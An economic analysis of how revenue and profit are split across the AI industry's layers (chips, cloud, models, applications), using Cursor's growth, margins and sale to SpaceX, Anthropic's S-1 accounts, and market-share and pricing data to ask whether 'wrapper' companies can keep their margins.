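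The model had not changed. A Cowork plugin consists mostly of written instructions and connections to other programs. To review a contract, for example, Claude follows the legal plugin's instructions to compare each clause with the company's usual terms, mark any that differ and suggest new wording. Anthropic published the plugins as open source, so anyone could read and copy the instructions. By the usual definition, the legal plugin was itself a thin wrapper that Anthropic had written around its own model.

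Investors reacted within days. Bloomberg estimated that software, financial services and asset management companies lost about $285 billion in market value (Monasterio, 2026, *After Anthropic, AI's low-calorie growth is over*). Shares in Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, fell by as much as 18%, and shares in LegalZoom, which helps people prepare legal documents, by nearly 20%.

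These companies' shares could have fallen that far without any of them losing a customer, because a share's value depends partly on how fast investors expect profit to grow. A simple way to value a share is to divide next year's expected profit per share by the difference between the return investors require and the growth rate they expect. Suppose a company will earn $1 a share next year, investors require a 9% return, and they expect profit to grow by 5% a year indefinitely. The share is worth $1 ÷ (0.09 − 0.05), or $25. If investors then expect growth of 4%, the share is worth $1 ÷ (0.09 − 0.04), or $20, which is a fifth less although next year's profit hasn't changed.

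The $285 billion therefore reflected a forecast of profits, many of them years away. It also covered companies that a contract-review plugin couldn't directly replace, including asset managers. Investors were probably guessing how many other kinds of software Anthropic would enter, and some may have sold because others were selling.

Thomson Reuters made a very different forecast later that week. Excluding acquisitions, sales of businesses and currency movements, its revenue had grown by about 7% in 2025, and it expected growth of 7.5 to 8% in 2026. Its managers know more about their customers than outside investors do, but they have a reason to sound confident.

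Annual revenue would be slow to show a loss of customers. If a law firm signed a three-year contract in 2025, it will keep paying until 2028 even if its lawyers have stopped using the product. The first signs of trouble would be fewer renewals, lower prices on new contracts, or firms buying access for fewer lawyers.

Rogo and Hebbia, two younger companies in a similar position, sell AI tools to banks and investment firms, a market that Anthropic has also entered. The Information reported that revenue was rising at both, even as Claude's finance product threatened them. Their growth is evidence against the idea that customers leave as soon as a model company offers something similar, though they might have grown faster without competition from Anthropic.

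Monasterio expects model companies to push much further into their customers' markets because they have to pay for the enormous amounts of computing power they have committed to buy. He argues that they are right to replace startups with "no real edge", and that customers usually benefit when they do. He makes an exception for firms with specialized data and the trust of a cautious industry. He has an interest in that exception because he runs Kalepa, an AI company that sells to insurers.

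### Canva, Harvey and Sierra

Canva, Harvey and Sierra all sell products that a model company could partly imitate.

| Company | Product | Annualized revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Canva | Design software | About $4 billion at the end of 2025 |
| Harvey | AI tools for lawyers | About $190 million at the end of 2025 |
| Sierra | AI agents for customer service | About $150 million in February 2026 |

Canva had been selling design software for years before it added generative AI, so it is not a wrapper. But many of its customers want a quick poster or a picture for social media, and ChatGPT can now make both. Canva's revenue kept growing after OpenAI put a much better image generator into ChatGPT in March 2025. A generated poster is often only a first draft. Someone still has to correct the date, match the company's exact colors, make versions in several sizes and get a colleague's approval, all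 of which they can do in Canva's editor. Canva also has an app inside ChatGPT, so it can gain some customers through the chatbot as well as lose some to it.

Harvey is much closer to a wrapper. Harvey originally relied on OpenAI's models, and OpenAI's startup fund was one of its first investors. In 2025 it added models from Anthropic and Google and arranged for its users to search LexisNexis's case law. A law firm pays Harvey for access to those sources, connections to the firm's document system, and controls that keep one client's papers away from lawyers working for another.

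Harvey's revenue figure dates from shortly before Anthropic released its legal plugin, so it is too early to reflect whether the plugin hurt Harvey. Investors valued Harvey at $8 billion in December 2025 and $11 billion in March 2026. Within about two months of the plugin's release, stock market investors had lowered their valuations of legal publishers, while private investors had raised theirs of Harvey. Both groups were forecasting, and their forecasts may be compatible, because some investors probably expect Harvey to win work that AI takes from the publishers.

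Sierra usually charges a company only when its agent resolves a customer's problem. Suppose it charges $2 for each success and pays model companies 20 cents of that. If the model companies doubled their prices, Sierra would have $1.60 instead of $1.80 left for its other costs and profit. Someone who calls about a broken router doesn't care which model answers, so Sierra can also choose a cheaper model that does the job. Cursor was far more dependent on its supplier because many software developers care which model writes their code.

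### How Cursor grew

Cursor is an editor for writing computer programs. Four classmates from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology founded its maker, Anysphere, in 2022 and launched the product in March 2023. They built it on VS Code, Microsoft's free, open-source editor, and added AI models that could suggest the next few lines, answer questions about a project and, later, make changes across many files.

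*“AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路*, by 鲍 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives the company's revenue for two financial years. *Cursor*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, estimates the company's annualized revenue. The April figure comes from PitchBook's *SpaceX x Cursor* (2026).

| Period | Measure | Cursor's revenue | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2025 | Revenue received | $32 million | 鲍 |
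| Year to January 2026 | Revenue received | About $770 million | 鲍 |
| End of 2025 | Annualized | $1.2 billion | Sacra |
| April 2026 | Annualized | $2 billion | PitchBook |
| May 2026 | Annualized | $4 billion | Sacra |

The last figure is uncertain, since 鲍 reports only $2.7 billion at about the same time. Even at the lower figure, Cursor's revenue would have more than doubled in under six months. According to Sacra, large companies accounted for about 60% of revenue.

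Much of this money went to Anthropic, whose Claude models were especially good at programming. *The Quiet, Galactic Ambitions of Cursor CEO Michael Truell*, a Business Insider profile by Goel and Rollet (2026), gives the fullest account of the relationship. One Cursor employee told them that Cursor had at one point supplied roughly 40 to 50% of Anthropic's revenue.

Cursor can't have supplied 40% of Anthropic's revenue in any full year. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in 2025 to nearly $4.6 billion, according to *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026), which draws on Reuters' reporting of Anthropic's share prospectus, so its 2024 revenue must have been about $380 million. To supply 40% of that, Cursor would have had to pay Anthropic more than $150 million, nearly five times Cursor's own revenue for the year to January 2025. In 2025, no customer supplied more than 12% of Anthropic's revenue. The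 employee may have been thinking of a very short period, or of only part of Anthropic's business.

The prospectus shows that Anthropic depended heavily on two unnamed customers, each of which accounted for 12% of its 2025 revenue, or about $550 million. Some investors guessed that they were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, a rival coding product owned by Microsoft. VentureBeat described Anthropic's relationships with Cursor and GitHub Copilot as a source of both leverage and vulnerability.

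### Claude Code overtakes it

Anthropic released a test version of its own coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. According to a person familiar with the discussions, its executives had privately reassured Cursor's managers that Claude Code was more of a research effort than a major commercial push. If that account is right, the reassurance was a much weaker commitment than Intel's to its partners, because it didn't change what Anthropic would earn if the product succeeded.

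Claude Code also needed much less of what Cursor had built. Cursor's users worked in an editor, where they could read the code and accept or reject each suggestion. In the original Claude Code, the user typed a task into a plain text window, and the model found the right files, changed them, ran the tests and tried again if the tests failed. As models became more reliable, developers needed to look at the code less often, so a good editor was worth less even though nobody had copied it.

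By February 2026 Claude Code had annualized revenue of $2.5 billion, about $500 million more than Cursor's, and developers were posting that they had canceled their Cursor subscriptions. Cursor's managers were already worried because Anthropic had cut off access to its models for Windsurf, another coding startup, while OpenAI was negotiating to buy it. On January 5 Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, had called a company-wide meeting that one employee described as an "emergency" meeting.

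Cursor's sales rose faster after February than before, so Claude Code does not appear to have been replacing it. Both products were winning customers in a market growing very quickly, and Claude Code's lead means Anthropic won more of the new spending. Some customers did cancel their Cursor subscriptions, but social media posts don't show how many.

Cursor found it hard to raise its prices, though. *Cursor price hikes push enterprises to Claude Code, and beyond* (Constantin, July 2026) reported that higher prices were sending large customers to Claude Code. Some firms avoided both products by using open-source scaffolds, which cut their bills by 97% in the best case. These savings fit the experiments in which strong models did about as well in simple scaffolds as in elaborate ones.

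### Selling below cost

According to 鲍, Cursor had negative gross margins, meaning it spent more to supply its product than customers paid for it. 鲍 gives no figure, but the prospectus allows a rough check. If Cursor was one of Anthropic's two largest customers, it paid Anthropic about $550 million in 2025, or about 72% of the $770 million it received over almost the same twelve months. Spending another $220 million on other companies' models, its own servers and free users would have reduced its gross margin to zero.

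Subscriptions made the problem worse. Suppose Cursor charges $20 a month and pays its model suppliers 5 cents for each request. A user who makes 100 requests a month costs it $5, and one who makes 1,000 costs it $50. The product loses money on its heaviest users, and better agents increase the loss because they make many more requests for each task. In June 2025 Cursor limited how much model use its $20 plan covered, and in July it apologized after customers complained about unexpected charges.

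Anthropic could offer heavy users a better deal than Cursor could. In March 2026 Forbes reported an estimate by Cursor that a $200 monthly subscription to Claude Code could have covered up to $2,000 worth of computing the year before. The article said the figure had since risen to about $5,000. These amounts seem to be based on the prices Anthropic charges API customers, not its own costs, which are probably much lower. But Cursor would lose money matching a $200 plan if it had to pay anything close to API prices for the same usage.

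This resembles the earlier example of a price squeeze, except that Anthropic could squeeze Cursor by selling the finished service cheaply to the same developers, without raising its API prices. These developers gained, unlike the users in the earlier example.

Anthropic gained less from each customer who switched than the customer's spending would suggest. Suppose a developer moves $100 a month of spending from Cursor to Claude Code, and Cursor had been paying Anthropic $72 of it. Anthropic's revenue rises by only $28. If the developer uses Claude Code more heavily than Cursor, Anthropic's extra computing costs could easily exceed $28. Cursor loses $100 in sales but avoids the cost of serving the customer, which may have been more than $100.

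In the short run, Anthropic may have gained nothing from such a customer, and Cursor may even have been better off. But the chance to make money from that developer later passed from Cursor to Anthropic. Cursor could have sent the developer's requests to OpenAI or to a model of its own, and Claude Code removed that risk for Anthropic. Microsoft gave away Internet Explorer for a similar reason, although Claude Code also brings in billions of dollars a year.

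As Anthropic grew, it came to depend less on Cursor. If Cursor had moved all of its business elsewhere in 2025, Anthropic might have lost an eighth of its sales. In the first nine months of 2026, no customer supplied more than 10% of Anthropic's revenue, according to Sacra.

### A model of its own

At the January meeting, Truell said that Cursor needed to build its own model. The company had already released a first version, Composer, in October 2025 to reduce its dependence on the leading model companies and gain more control over its prices.

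Cursor built Composer 2, released in March 2026, by further training Kimi, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on programming tasks. Training a large model from scratch would have taken far more computing power than Cursor had. Cursor didn't mention Kimi at the release, and acknowledged using it only after a user found the name in the software.

Cursor says that more than 85% of Composer 2.5, which it released in May, is its own work. Goel and Rollet take this to mean that Kimi makes up only a small part of the finished product. The percentage probably refers to computing power used in training, as a similar claim about Composer 2 did. If so, it doesn't measure how much of the model's ability came from each company. Cursor's training could still depend on abilities that Kimi already had.

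Even so, open weights let Cursor build its own model, Composer, an option Jasper didn't have in 2022. Suppose, hypothetically, that a customer pays $100 a month and needs $110 worth of Anthropic's models. If Cursor can do half of that work with Composer at a fifth of the cost, it pays $55 to Anthropic and $11 to run Composer. Its costs drop to $66, and a $10 loss becomes a $34 gross profit.

The improvement seems to have been smaller. In April 2026 TechCrunch reported that Cursor's gross margin had become slightly positive, partly because of Composer and cheaper outside models. Cursor was making money on large companies but still losing it on individual developers. Composer's speed and low price appealed to customers with rising AI bills, but it did not lead the main rankings of AI models.

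### SpaceX buys Cursor

Cursor found the computing power it lacked at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which had absorbed his AI company, xAI, in February 2026. In April, SpaceX announced that it could either buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay $10 billion for the two companies' work together (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, in Fortune). If the sale had fallen through, Cursor would still have received a $1.5 billion termination fee and $8.5 billion of free computing power, according to Goel and Rollet's account of SpaceX's share filing.

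SpaceX signed a binding agreement to buy Cursor in June, a few days after it first sold shares to the public. *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official* (Dina, 2026) reports that Cursor's owners would receive SpaceX shares instead of cash, with the number depending on the average share price over the seven trading days before completion. If the price fell before those seven days, the owners would simply receive more shares, but they would bear the risk of any fall after completion.

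The purchase closed in August. In its announcement, Cursor (2026) said SpaceX's computing power would let it build models that were stronger and cheaper to run.

SpaceX wanted help improving xAI's model, Grok, which had lagged behind its rivals in programming. Cursor had customers in 60% of the 500 largest American companies and a detailed record of how developers used AI. Musk said that recent versions of Grok had improved significantly after training on "a lot" of Cursor's data. A company that already had the best coding model would have had less to gain from that data, so Cursor may have been worth more to SpaceX than to Anthropic.

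### Did the supplier or the wrapper win?

Cursor's history supports two opposite conclusions about wrappers. On one reading, it confirms what critics had predicted. Cursor found the customers and proved that developers would pay, and then its supplier released a competing product and overtook it within a year. Cursor couldn't earn a comfortable margin on the supplier's models, and by August 2026 it was part of another model company and no longer an independent wrapper.

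Truell's change of course supports this reading. He had spoken of building Cursor for the long term, and the deal surprised many employees. Ali Partovi, one of Cursor's first investors, described him as the kind of founder who resists selling. 鲍 also reports that Cursor had repeatedly struggled to raise money. A company with healthy margins and a secure supplier would have faced less pressure to sell.

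On the other reading, the owners of the wrapper did very well. Investors had valued Cursor at less than $3 billion at the beginning of 2025, and about a year and a half later SpaceX paid its owners $60 billion in shares, more than twice what Salesforce paid for Slack. Cursor had earned little or no gross profit, but SpaceX was paying for what it expected to do with Cursor later.

However, the price doesn't prove that Cursor had created $60 billion of value. PitchBook's analysts, who were skeptical about the deal, valued SpaceX's core business at about $1.5 trillion and considered the rest of its rumored $2 trillion valuation a premium for a good story. If SpaceX shares were worth only three-quarters of their price, Cursor's owners received about $45 billion of value, and the other $15 billion would have come from people who overpaid for the shares.

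SpaceX also has to earn back the $60 billion. If its investors require a 10% return, it needs about $6 billion of extra profit a year, which is more than Cursor's annualized revenue in May 2026. Some of that profit could come from improving Grok or from using computers that would otherwise sit idle, but nobody outside SpaceX can yet measure either.

Cursor's value rose roughly in line with its revenue after it released the first Composer model. In November 2025, shortly after that release, Cursor was worth $29.3 billion and had annualized revenue of about $1 billion. The April sale price of $60 billion was 30 times annualized revenue, according to PitchBook, which is almost the same multiple. If buyers had thought that Composer made each dollar of revenue much more valuable, the multiple should have risen. Composer may still have helped by keeping customers and by stopping the multiple from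 falling, as multiples often do when a company grows.

Competition among model companies probably mattered more. Anthropic had little reason to buy Cursor because it had already built its own version. SpaceX, a second platform owner, was behind in programming and had plenty of money, but it couldn't quickly copy Cursor's millions of users or their data. If Anthropic had been the only serious model company, Cursor's owners would have been in a much weaker position.

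Model companies and the companies that build on their models are also expanding into new kinds of work. PYMNTS's *Cursor Prepares Workplace Agent to Challenge Claude Cowork* (2026) reports that Cursor was developing a general office agent to compete with Claude Cowork. Anthropic had expanded from models into coding and then into office work, and Cursor, an application company, was also moving from coding into office work. This is the blurring of borders that Benedict Evans expected, except that the model companies are taking part in it.

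### The same conditions as earlier software?

Products built on databases and clouds tended to stay profitable when they met the conditions described earlier, such as being able to change suppliers. Jasper, Cursor and Harvey met these conditions to very different degrees.

| Condition | Jasper, late 2022 | Cursor, late 2025 | Harvey, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can change suppliers | Few good alternatives to OpenAI | Partly, though many developers wanted Claude | Yes, it uses three companies' models |
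| Code is a small part of the product | No, ChatGPT could do most of the job | Partly, since it also served large companies' needs | Mostly, since firms pay for sources, connections and controls |
| No rival already sells to the same buyer | No, marketers already had Microsoft's or Google's office software | No, Microsoft sold Copilot to the same companies | Doubtful, since Microsoft and legal publishers sell to law firms |
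| Customers need it on competing platforms | Very little | Some wanted several companies' models in one place | Some, for the same reason |
| The scarcest asset's owner can't take the margin | Unclear | No, Anthropic's models took most of the revenue | Unclear, since it needs LexisNexis's case law |

Jasper's troubles and Cursor's thin margins are both what one would expect under the conditions. Cursor's customers wanted one supplier's model, and that supplier knew it. Spotify has a similar problem with the owners of famous songs, but the scarcest asset in AI seems to stay scarce for months rather than decades. Cursor could train a cheaper substitute for some of Claude's work, while Spotify can't record its own version of a hit.

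The conditions don't predict what a buyer will pay. Cursor did badly on several of them but, like Slack, still sold for a high price. An application's shareholders can do well if another company needs the application to compete with the platform squeezing it.

These scores also benefit from hindsight. It is easy to decide that Jasper's code was most of its product after seeing how many customers considered ChatGPT a substitute. Harvey is a fairer test because Anthropic entered its market on a known date and the result isn't known yet. If the conditions are useful, law firms should keep renewing their contracts with Harvey through 2027 and 2028 at prices that leave it a good gross margin, even though they can run Anthropic's legal plugin for little more than the cost of the model.

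## Which layer earns the money from AI today?

Cursor paid Anthropic much of the money it collected from customers, and Anthropic paid much of its own income to the companies that rent it computers. Each company reported the money as revenue, so adding up their revenues counts the same dollar several times.

In an invented example, a customer pays an application maker $100. The application maker pays a model company $60, the model company pays a cloud company $30, and the cloud company spends $15 on chips.

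| Layer | Revenue | Paid to the layer below | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | $100 | $60 | $40 |
| Model | $60 | $30 | $30 |
| Cloud | $30 | $15 | $15 |
| Chips | $15 | $0 | $15 |
| Total | $205 | $105 | $100 |

The revenues add up to $205, although the customer spent only $100. Value added, here a firm's revenue minus what it pays the layer below, adds up to $100. The application maker has 49% of the revenue but 40% of the value added, while the chip maker has 7% of the revenue and 15% of the value added. Adding up revenues overstates the share of the layers nearest the customer, because their revenue includes money they pass on to the layers below.

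The total can also change even if demand stays the same. If the model company sells its own application, as Anthropic does with Claude Code, to the same customer for $100, the revenues add up to only $145, and the industry would seem to have shrunk by 29%.

Value added is a better starting point than revenue, but it isn't profit, since the application maker still has to pay its staff out of the $40. The research firm Exponential View used almost the same figures to describe a payment to Cursor, according to Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy*. Exponential View modeled the accounts of more than 1,000 companies to remove the double counting. It estimates that customers paid $110 billion for generative AI in the twelve months to mid-2026, and by then were spending at a rate of $175 billion a year.

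Other totals differ widely because they cover different things. Dubach's *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* compares four well-known figures published in 2025, the largest of which is forty times the smallest. One of the four is the $37 billion in Menlo Ventures' *State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (2025), which leaves out chips and any AI features that software companies added to existing products.

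### Chips and clouds

In November 2026 Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion and net income of $65.3 billion, or 56% of revenue. That quarter's revenue was more than customers had paid for generative AI in the whole year to mid-2026.

Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and similar companies accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data center sales for the quarter (Tunguz, 2026, *Engineering at Machine Speed*). Smaller cloud companies and AI developers accounted for most of the other $47.5 billion.

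Nvidia's suppliers also have high margins. Micron, which makes the memory that AI chips need, had a gross margin of 74.4% in one quarter of its 2026 financial year and expected about 81% in the next, according to Suzuki Shoten's *Decomposing the AI Value Chain in the Agentic Era*. TSMC's gross margin was 59.9% in 2025.

The cloud companies' profit from AI is harder to determine because they don't report it separately. After removing double counting, Exponential View estimated that the hosting layer had 82% of generative AI revenue in early 2026, down from 89% two years before. Model companies had 11% and applications 7%. Hosting gets far more than the $30 in the example, probably because model companies also rent computers to train new models and pay for some of this with investors' money.

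The cloud companies' 82% has to cover the chips they buy. Accountants spread the cost of a chip over its expected life, usually six years, and call each year's portion depreciation. According to Business Engineer, quarterly AI revenue exceeded depreciation on AI equipment for the first time at the end of 2025. By early 2026 the cloud companies had 19% headroom, from which they still had to pay for electricity and staff. Assuming chips last eight years raises the headroom to 36%, so whether the cloud companies make a profit may depend on how long the chips stay useful.

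### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic first published detailed accounts in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares to the public. It added third-quarter results a week later, which Rijo (2026) describes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The figures below for the first two quarters are estimates based on computing costs from Sacra.

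| 2026 | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7 billion | About $3.4 billion | −$1.7 billion |
| April to June | $11.6 billion | About $5.6 billion | +$1.0 billion |
| July to September | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | −$0.6 billion |

Anthropic blamed the third-quarter loss mainly on $5 billion spent on computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity booked years ahead, and on $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations to charity. Over the nine months, its operations generated a net $6.6 billion in cash, compared with an outflow of $2 billion a year earlier.

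The net loss for those nine months was $104 billion, but $94 billion of it came from revaluing notes and similar financing. The notes were loans that investors could exchange for shares. As Anthropic became more valuable, so did the shares it owed, and it had to record the increase as a loss. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that this kind of loss is a poor measure of whether the business makes money.

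Anthropic's computing bill covers both answering customers' requests and developing new models. *AI Value Capture*, a summary by bayesiansapien (2026) of research by SemiAnalysis, puts the gross margin on answering requests at 70% in May 2026, up from 38%. If that margin held in the third quarter, serving customers cost about $5 billion, and the other $4.8 billion or so went mostly to training and research. A model company could cut training and research and become very profitable for a while, but rivals would soon have better models.

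The accounts don't separate API sales from sales of Anthropic's own products. They divide nine months of revenue into $26.3 billion from usage fees (79%) and $6.9 billion from subscriptions (21%). Usage fees include both what Harvey pays for requests to Claude and what a bank pays, on top of the basic account price, for its employees' use of Anthropic's own applications. So it is impossible to tell how much Anthropic earns by supplying other companies' applications and how much by competing with them.

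Anthropic has committed to spend far more than its customers have committed to pay it. Its spending commitments total about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due in the year to September 2027. Customers had signed contracts for only $13.8 billion of future revenue. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that many customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. The Chinese financial news outlet Yicai reports that about $214 billion of the commitments are conditional or can be cancelled, which reduces the risk somewhat.

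Anthropic still sold 956 million new shares at $83 each in November, raising $79.4 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). The price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026). If investors require a 9% return and expect profit to grow by 5% a year indefinitely, as in the earlier share-price example, Anthropic would have to earn a profit of $60 billion next year to justify that valuation. Its adjusted operating profit, which leaves out pay in shares and donations, was $4.1 billion for the nine months. The share price is therefore evidence of what investors expect the model layer to earn, but only weak evidence of what it earns now.

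### OpenAI and the application companies

Less is known about OpenAI's finances. Apoorv Agrawal, a partner at the investment firm Altimeter Capital, told Murawczyk of the Stanford Review in 2026 that OpenAI was rumored to have annualized revenue of $30 billion, compared with $45 billion for Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable?* estimates that GPT-5 alone had a gross margin of about 30%, so OpenAI seems to have made money running the model, before paying for research and other costs.

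OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues aren't directly comparable because the companies use different accounting methods, as Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* explains. If a customer bought $100 of model use through a cloud company that kept $20, OpenAI would report $80 of revenue and Anthropic would report $100. Some of Anthropic's reported revenue is therefore money that the cloud companies keep.

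Most application companies are private, and the available figures come from investors who want people to buy into the sector. The venture capital firm DVC estimates that applications spend 30 to 75% of their revenue on computing. The General Partnership's *Where the Sweetest Margins Live in Jensen’s 5-Layer Cake* gives a consistent range for gross margins, 20 to 60%. An application maker that keeps $40 of the customer's $100 would be around the middle of that range. Cursor's margin was only just above zero in April, far below the range.

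DVC estimates the revenue of applications that don't belong to a model company at only $5 to $8 billion, excluding a few makers of AI music, video and speech. This is probably too low by now, since Cursor alone had annualized revenue of at least $2.7 billion in May. But applications were clearly still a small part of the industry.

### Where the 70% estimate comes from

In a Stanford course in 2026, Agrawal presented a widely repeated estimate that chip companies earn about 70% of AI revenue and 79% of gross profit. According to *AI Supercycle Economics Part 1* by Fighter's World, he sorted companies into three layers, estimated each company's annualized revenue from AI and added up the results. He later gave new figures in the interview with Murawczyk.

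| Annualized revenue | April 2024 | 2026 lecture | 2026 interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | $75 billion | $300 billion | $300 billion |
| Cloud and other infrastructure | $10 billion | $75 billion | $150 billion |
| Applications, including model companies | $5 billion | $60 billion | $100 billion |
| Chips' share | 83% | 69% | 55% |

If the chip companies as a group have a gross margin of 75%, like Nvidia's, they earn $225 billion of gross profit on $300 billion of sales. For that to be 79% of the three layers' gross profit, the other two layers must earn about $60 billion on $135 billion of sales, an average margin of 44%. The chip companies' share was higher in 2024, at 87%, according to *The AI Stack Isn't Flipping*.

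The estimate gives a rough picture of who was receiving money in 2026, but little information about wrappers. Agrawal counted OpenAI and Anthropic as applications, and they made up about $55 billion of that layer's $60 billion. If Anthropic took all of Cursor's customers tomorrow, the chip companies' share would barely change.

The method also counts some money twice. Agrawal's $300 billion includes $25 billion for high-bandwidth memory, much of which chip designers buy and resell as part of their products. He also includes the fees model companies pay in the cloud companies' revenue, then counts the model companies' own revenue one layer up. In the $100 example, this kind of double counting made the chip maker look smaller than it was, so it can't explain why chips look so large.

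### Paying for chips before using them

Chip makers' share of AI revenue looks large mainly because cloud companies pay for chips up front and then use them for years. Suppose the chips in the $100 example last six years. The cloud company's $15 is then one year's share of the $90 it paid at the start. The chip maker reports all $90 in the first year and, if the customer keeps paying $100 a year, sells nothing more until year seven. Over the six years, the chip maker receives $90 of the customer's $600, or 15%, but its first-year revenue equals 90% of what the customer paid that year.

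The cloud companies keep buying computers because they expect demand to keep growing. Exponential View expected them to invest about $848 billion in 2026, $535 billion more than would be expected without AI. This is three times the rate at which customers were paying for generative AI in the middle of the year. The companies don't have to earn all of it back from AI sales, because some, such as Meta, also use the computers to choose advertisements.

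Depreciation allows a fairer comparison than chip sales. Business Engineer puts it at about $111 billion for AI equipment in 2026. If chips make up 60% of a data center's cost and last six years, and the rest lasts fourteen, then chips account for about $86 billion of that depreciation. This is about half of the $175 billion customers were paying annually. By this rough method, chip companies still take the largest single share, but it is far below the 170% that $300 billion of chip sales would imply.

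Nvidia has also helped finance its own customers. Tunguz counts $61 billion of investments over two years in other companies, mostly startups, and $164.5 billion of guarantees for leases and cloud capacity. If a startup spends $1 billion of Nvidia's investment on Nvidia chips, Nvidia reports $1 billion of sales but has only got its own cash back. It gets a lasting return only if the startup succeeds. DeLong writes in *Exponential View Has an Informed View of the Money Flows* that neither he nor anybody else knows whether even the final customers are paying because AI is useful now or because they want to be ready for later versions.

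### What happens when the shortage ends

Chip companies can charge high prices because customers want more chips than the companies can make. Tunguz's *Racing to Sustain Jevons' Paradox* reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expected demand to exceed Amazon's capacity in both 2026 and 2027. After TSMC expanded its capacity for packaging chips together with memory during 2025, the bottleneck shifted to the memory itself, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*.

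Rental prices show how quickly scarcity can come and go. Nvidia's H100, an older chip, first rented for $3.05 an hour on a one-year contract. The price fell to $1.70 by mid-2025, when people feared that the industry had overbuilt, and was back up to $2.40 a year later. In October 2026 the newer B200 cost $8.77 an hour for immediate use, while SpaceX had negotiated about $5.27 for computing capacity, according to Tunguz in *How Large is the AI Circle?*. The two prices may not be for identical chips, but the gap helps explain why buying $5 billion of computing power at short notice hurt Anthropic so much.

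Some of the profit from the shortage already goes to model companies. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, quoted in Tunguz (2026), estimated that a megawatt of computing power costs $10 to $15 million and brings Anthropic up to $50 million in revenue. SemiAnalysis thought that Nvidia and TSMC could have raised their prices further but chose not to, partly to avoid antitrust scrutiny. If so, the split of profit in 2026 depended partly on how much the chip companies chose to leave for their customers.

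Agrawal expects profits to move from chips to applications. He told Murawczyk that this has happened in every earlier technology cycle. Altimeter has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it would gain if he were right. History partly supports him. Intel and Microsoft replaced IBM as the main earners in PCs, but Intel was a chip company. An end to the shortage would lower chip makers' margins, and the savings would go to the cloud companies, the model companies or users, depending on where competition was weakest.

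One standard measure of competition adds up the squares of firms' percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. In Exponential View's figures, chips score 4,775, close to a market with two equal firms. Cloud hosting and applications both score about 2,600. Models score 1,594, like a market with about six equal firms, when shares are measured by tokens processed. Model companies therefore look least able to keep any savings.

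### Falling prices and free models

Processing a million tokens with a model as good as GPT-4 cost about $30 in 2023 and about 10 cents by mid-2026, according to Business Engineer. Customers didn't cut their spending by the same proportion, because they moved to better models and gave them longer tasks. Average prices fell from about $17 to $2 per million tokens in eighteen months, but a conversation about code uses about 3,400 tokens, while a coding agent can use 4.2 million on one task. A developer who paid 6 cents for one conversation at the old price would pay more than $8 for one such agent task at the new price.

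Exponential View estimates that each 10% cut in price leads customers to use 12 to 18% more tokens. Total spending then rises, but model companies' profit may not. Suppose a company sells 100 units at $1 each and spends 40 cents on each one, for a gross profit of $60. If it cuts the price to 90 cents and sells 118 units, its revenue rises to $106 but its gross profit drops to $59. If it sells 112 units, its gross profit is $56. Its gross profit rises only if its cost per unit also falls, as model companies' costs have been doing. The estimate may also overstate the effect of price, since models were getting much better over the same period.

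Anthropic's accounts contain direct evidence of falling prices. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that cheaper new models and negotiated discounts cost the company about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters. That was 3.5% of the quarter's sales. Greater usage added about ten times as much revenue as the lower prices took away.

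Customers who choose a model for each request have quickly moved away from the leading companies. On OpenRouter, the combined share of tokens going to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic fell from 72% to 33% in a year, according to Business Engineer. Most of the lost share went to DeepSeek, MiniMax, Tencent and Xiaomi, Chinese companies that mostly publish their models' weights. Many hosts can offer the same open-weight model, so competition pushes its price toward the cost of computing.

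OpenRouter's users are unusual because they signed up for a service that makes switching easy. Token counts are also a poor guide to spending, because a customer might send 90% of its tokens to a cheap model and still spend most of its budget on Claude. In data Tunguz reports from more than 10,000 businesses, Anthropic has 94% of the market for expensive models and OpenAI has 81% of the market for cheap ones. Customers who could leave Anthropic have mostly spent more instead. By September 2026, those who had been customers a year earlier were paying it about nine times as much.

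These figures are consistent if the leading companies can charge a premium for hard tasks and almost nothing extra for routine ones. Agrawal describes customers who use a leading model to plan a task and an open-weight model to carry it out. If so, Anthropic and OpenAI have to stay ahead to earn the premium, which means they have to keep paying for new models, much as American mobile networks had to keep paying for new equipment.

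### What users keep

Consumer surplus is what users gain from a product beyond the price they pay. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* measures it by asking people how much they would need to be paid to give up all AI tools for a month. Anyone who gives up a paid tool also saves its price, so the answers measure only the gain beyond that price.

Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes the first estimate, that Americans gained $97 billion from generative AI in 2024. OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google together earned about $7 billion from it in the United States that year. By 2026 the estimated gain had risen to about $14 billion a month, or $168 billion a year, compared with revenue of about $11 billion a month. The surveys behind these estimates already account for the price users pay, so the whole $14 billion is value that no company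 collects. Business Engineer puts that value at only $3 to $4 billion a month because it subtracts revenue from the gain.

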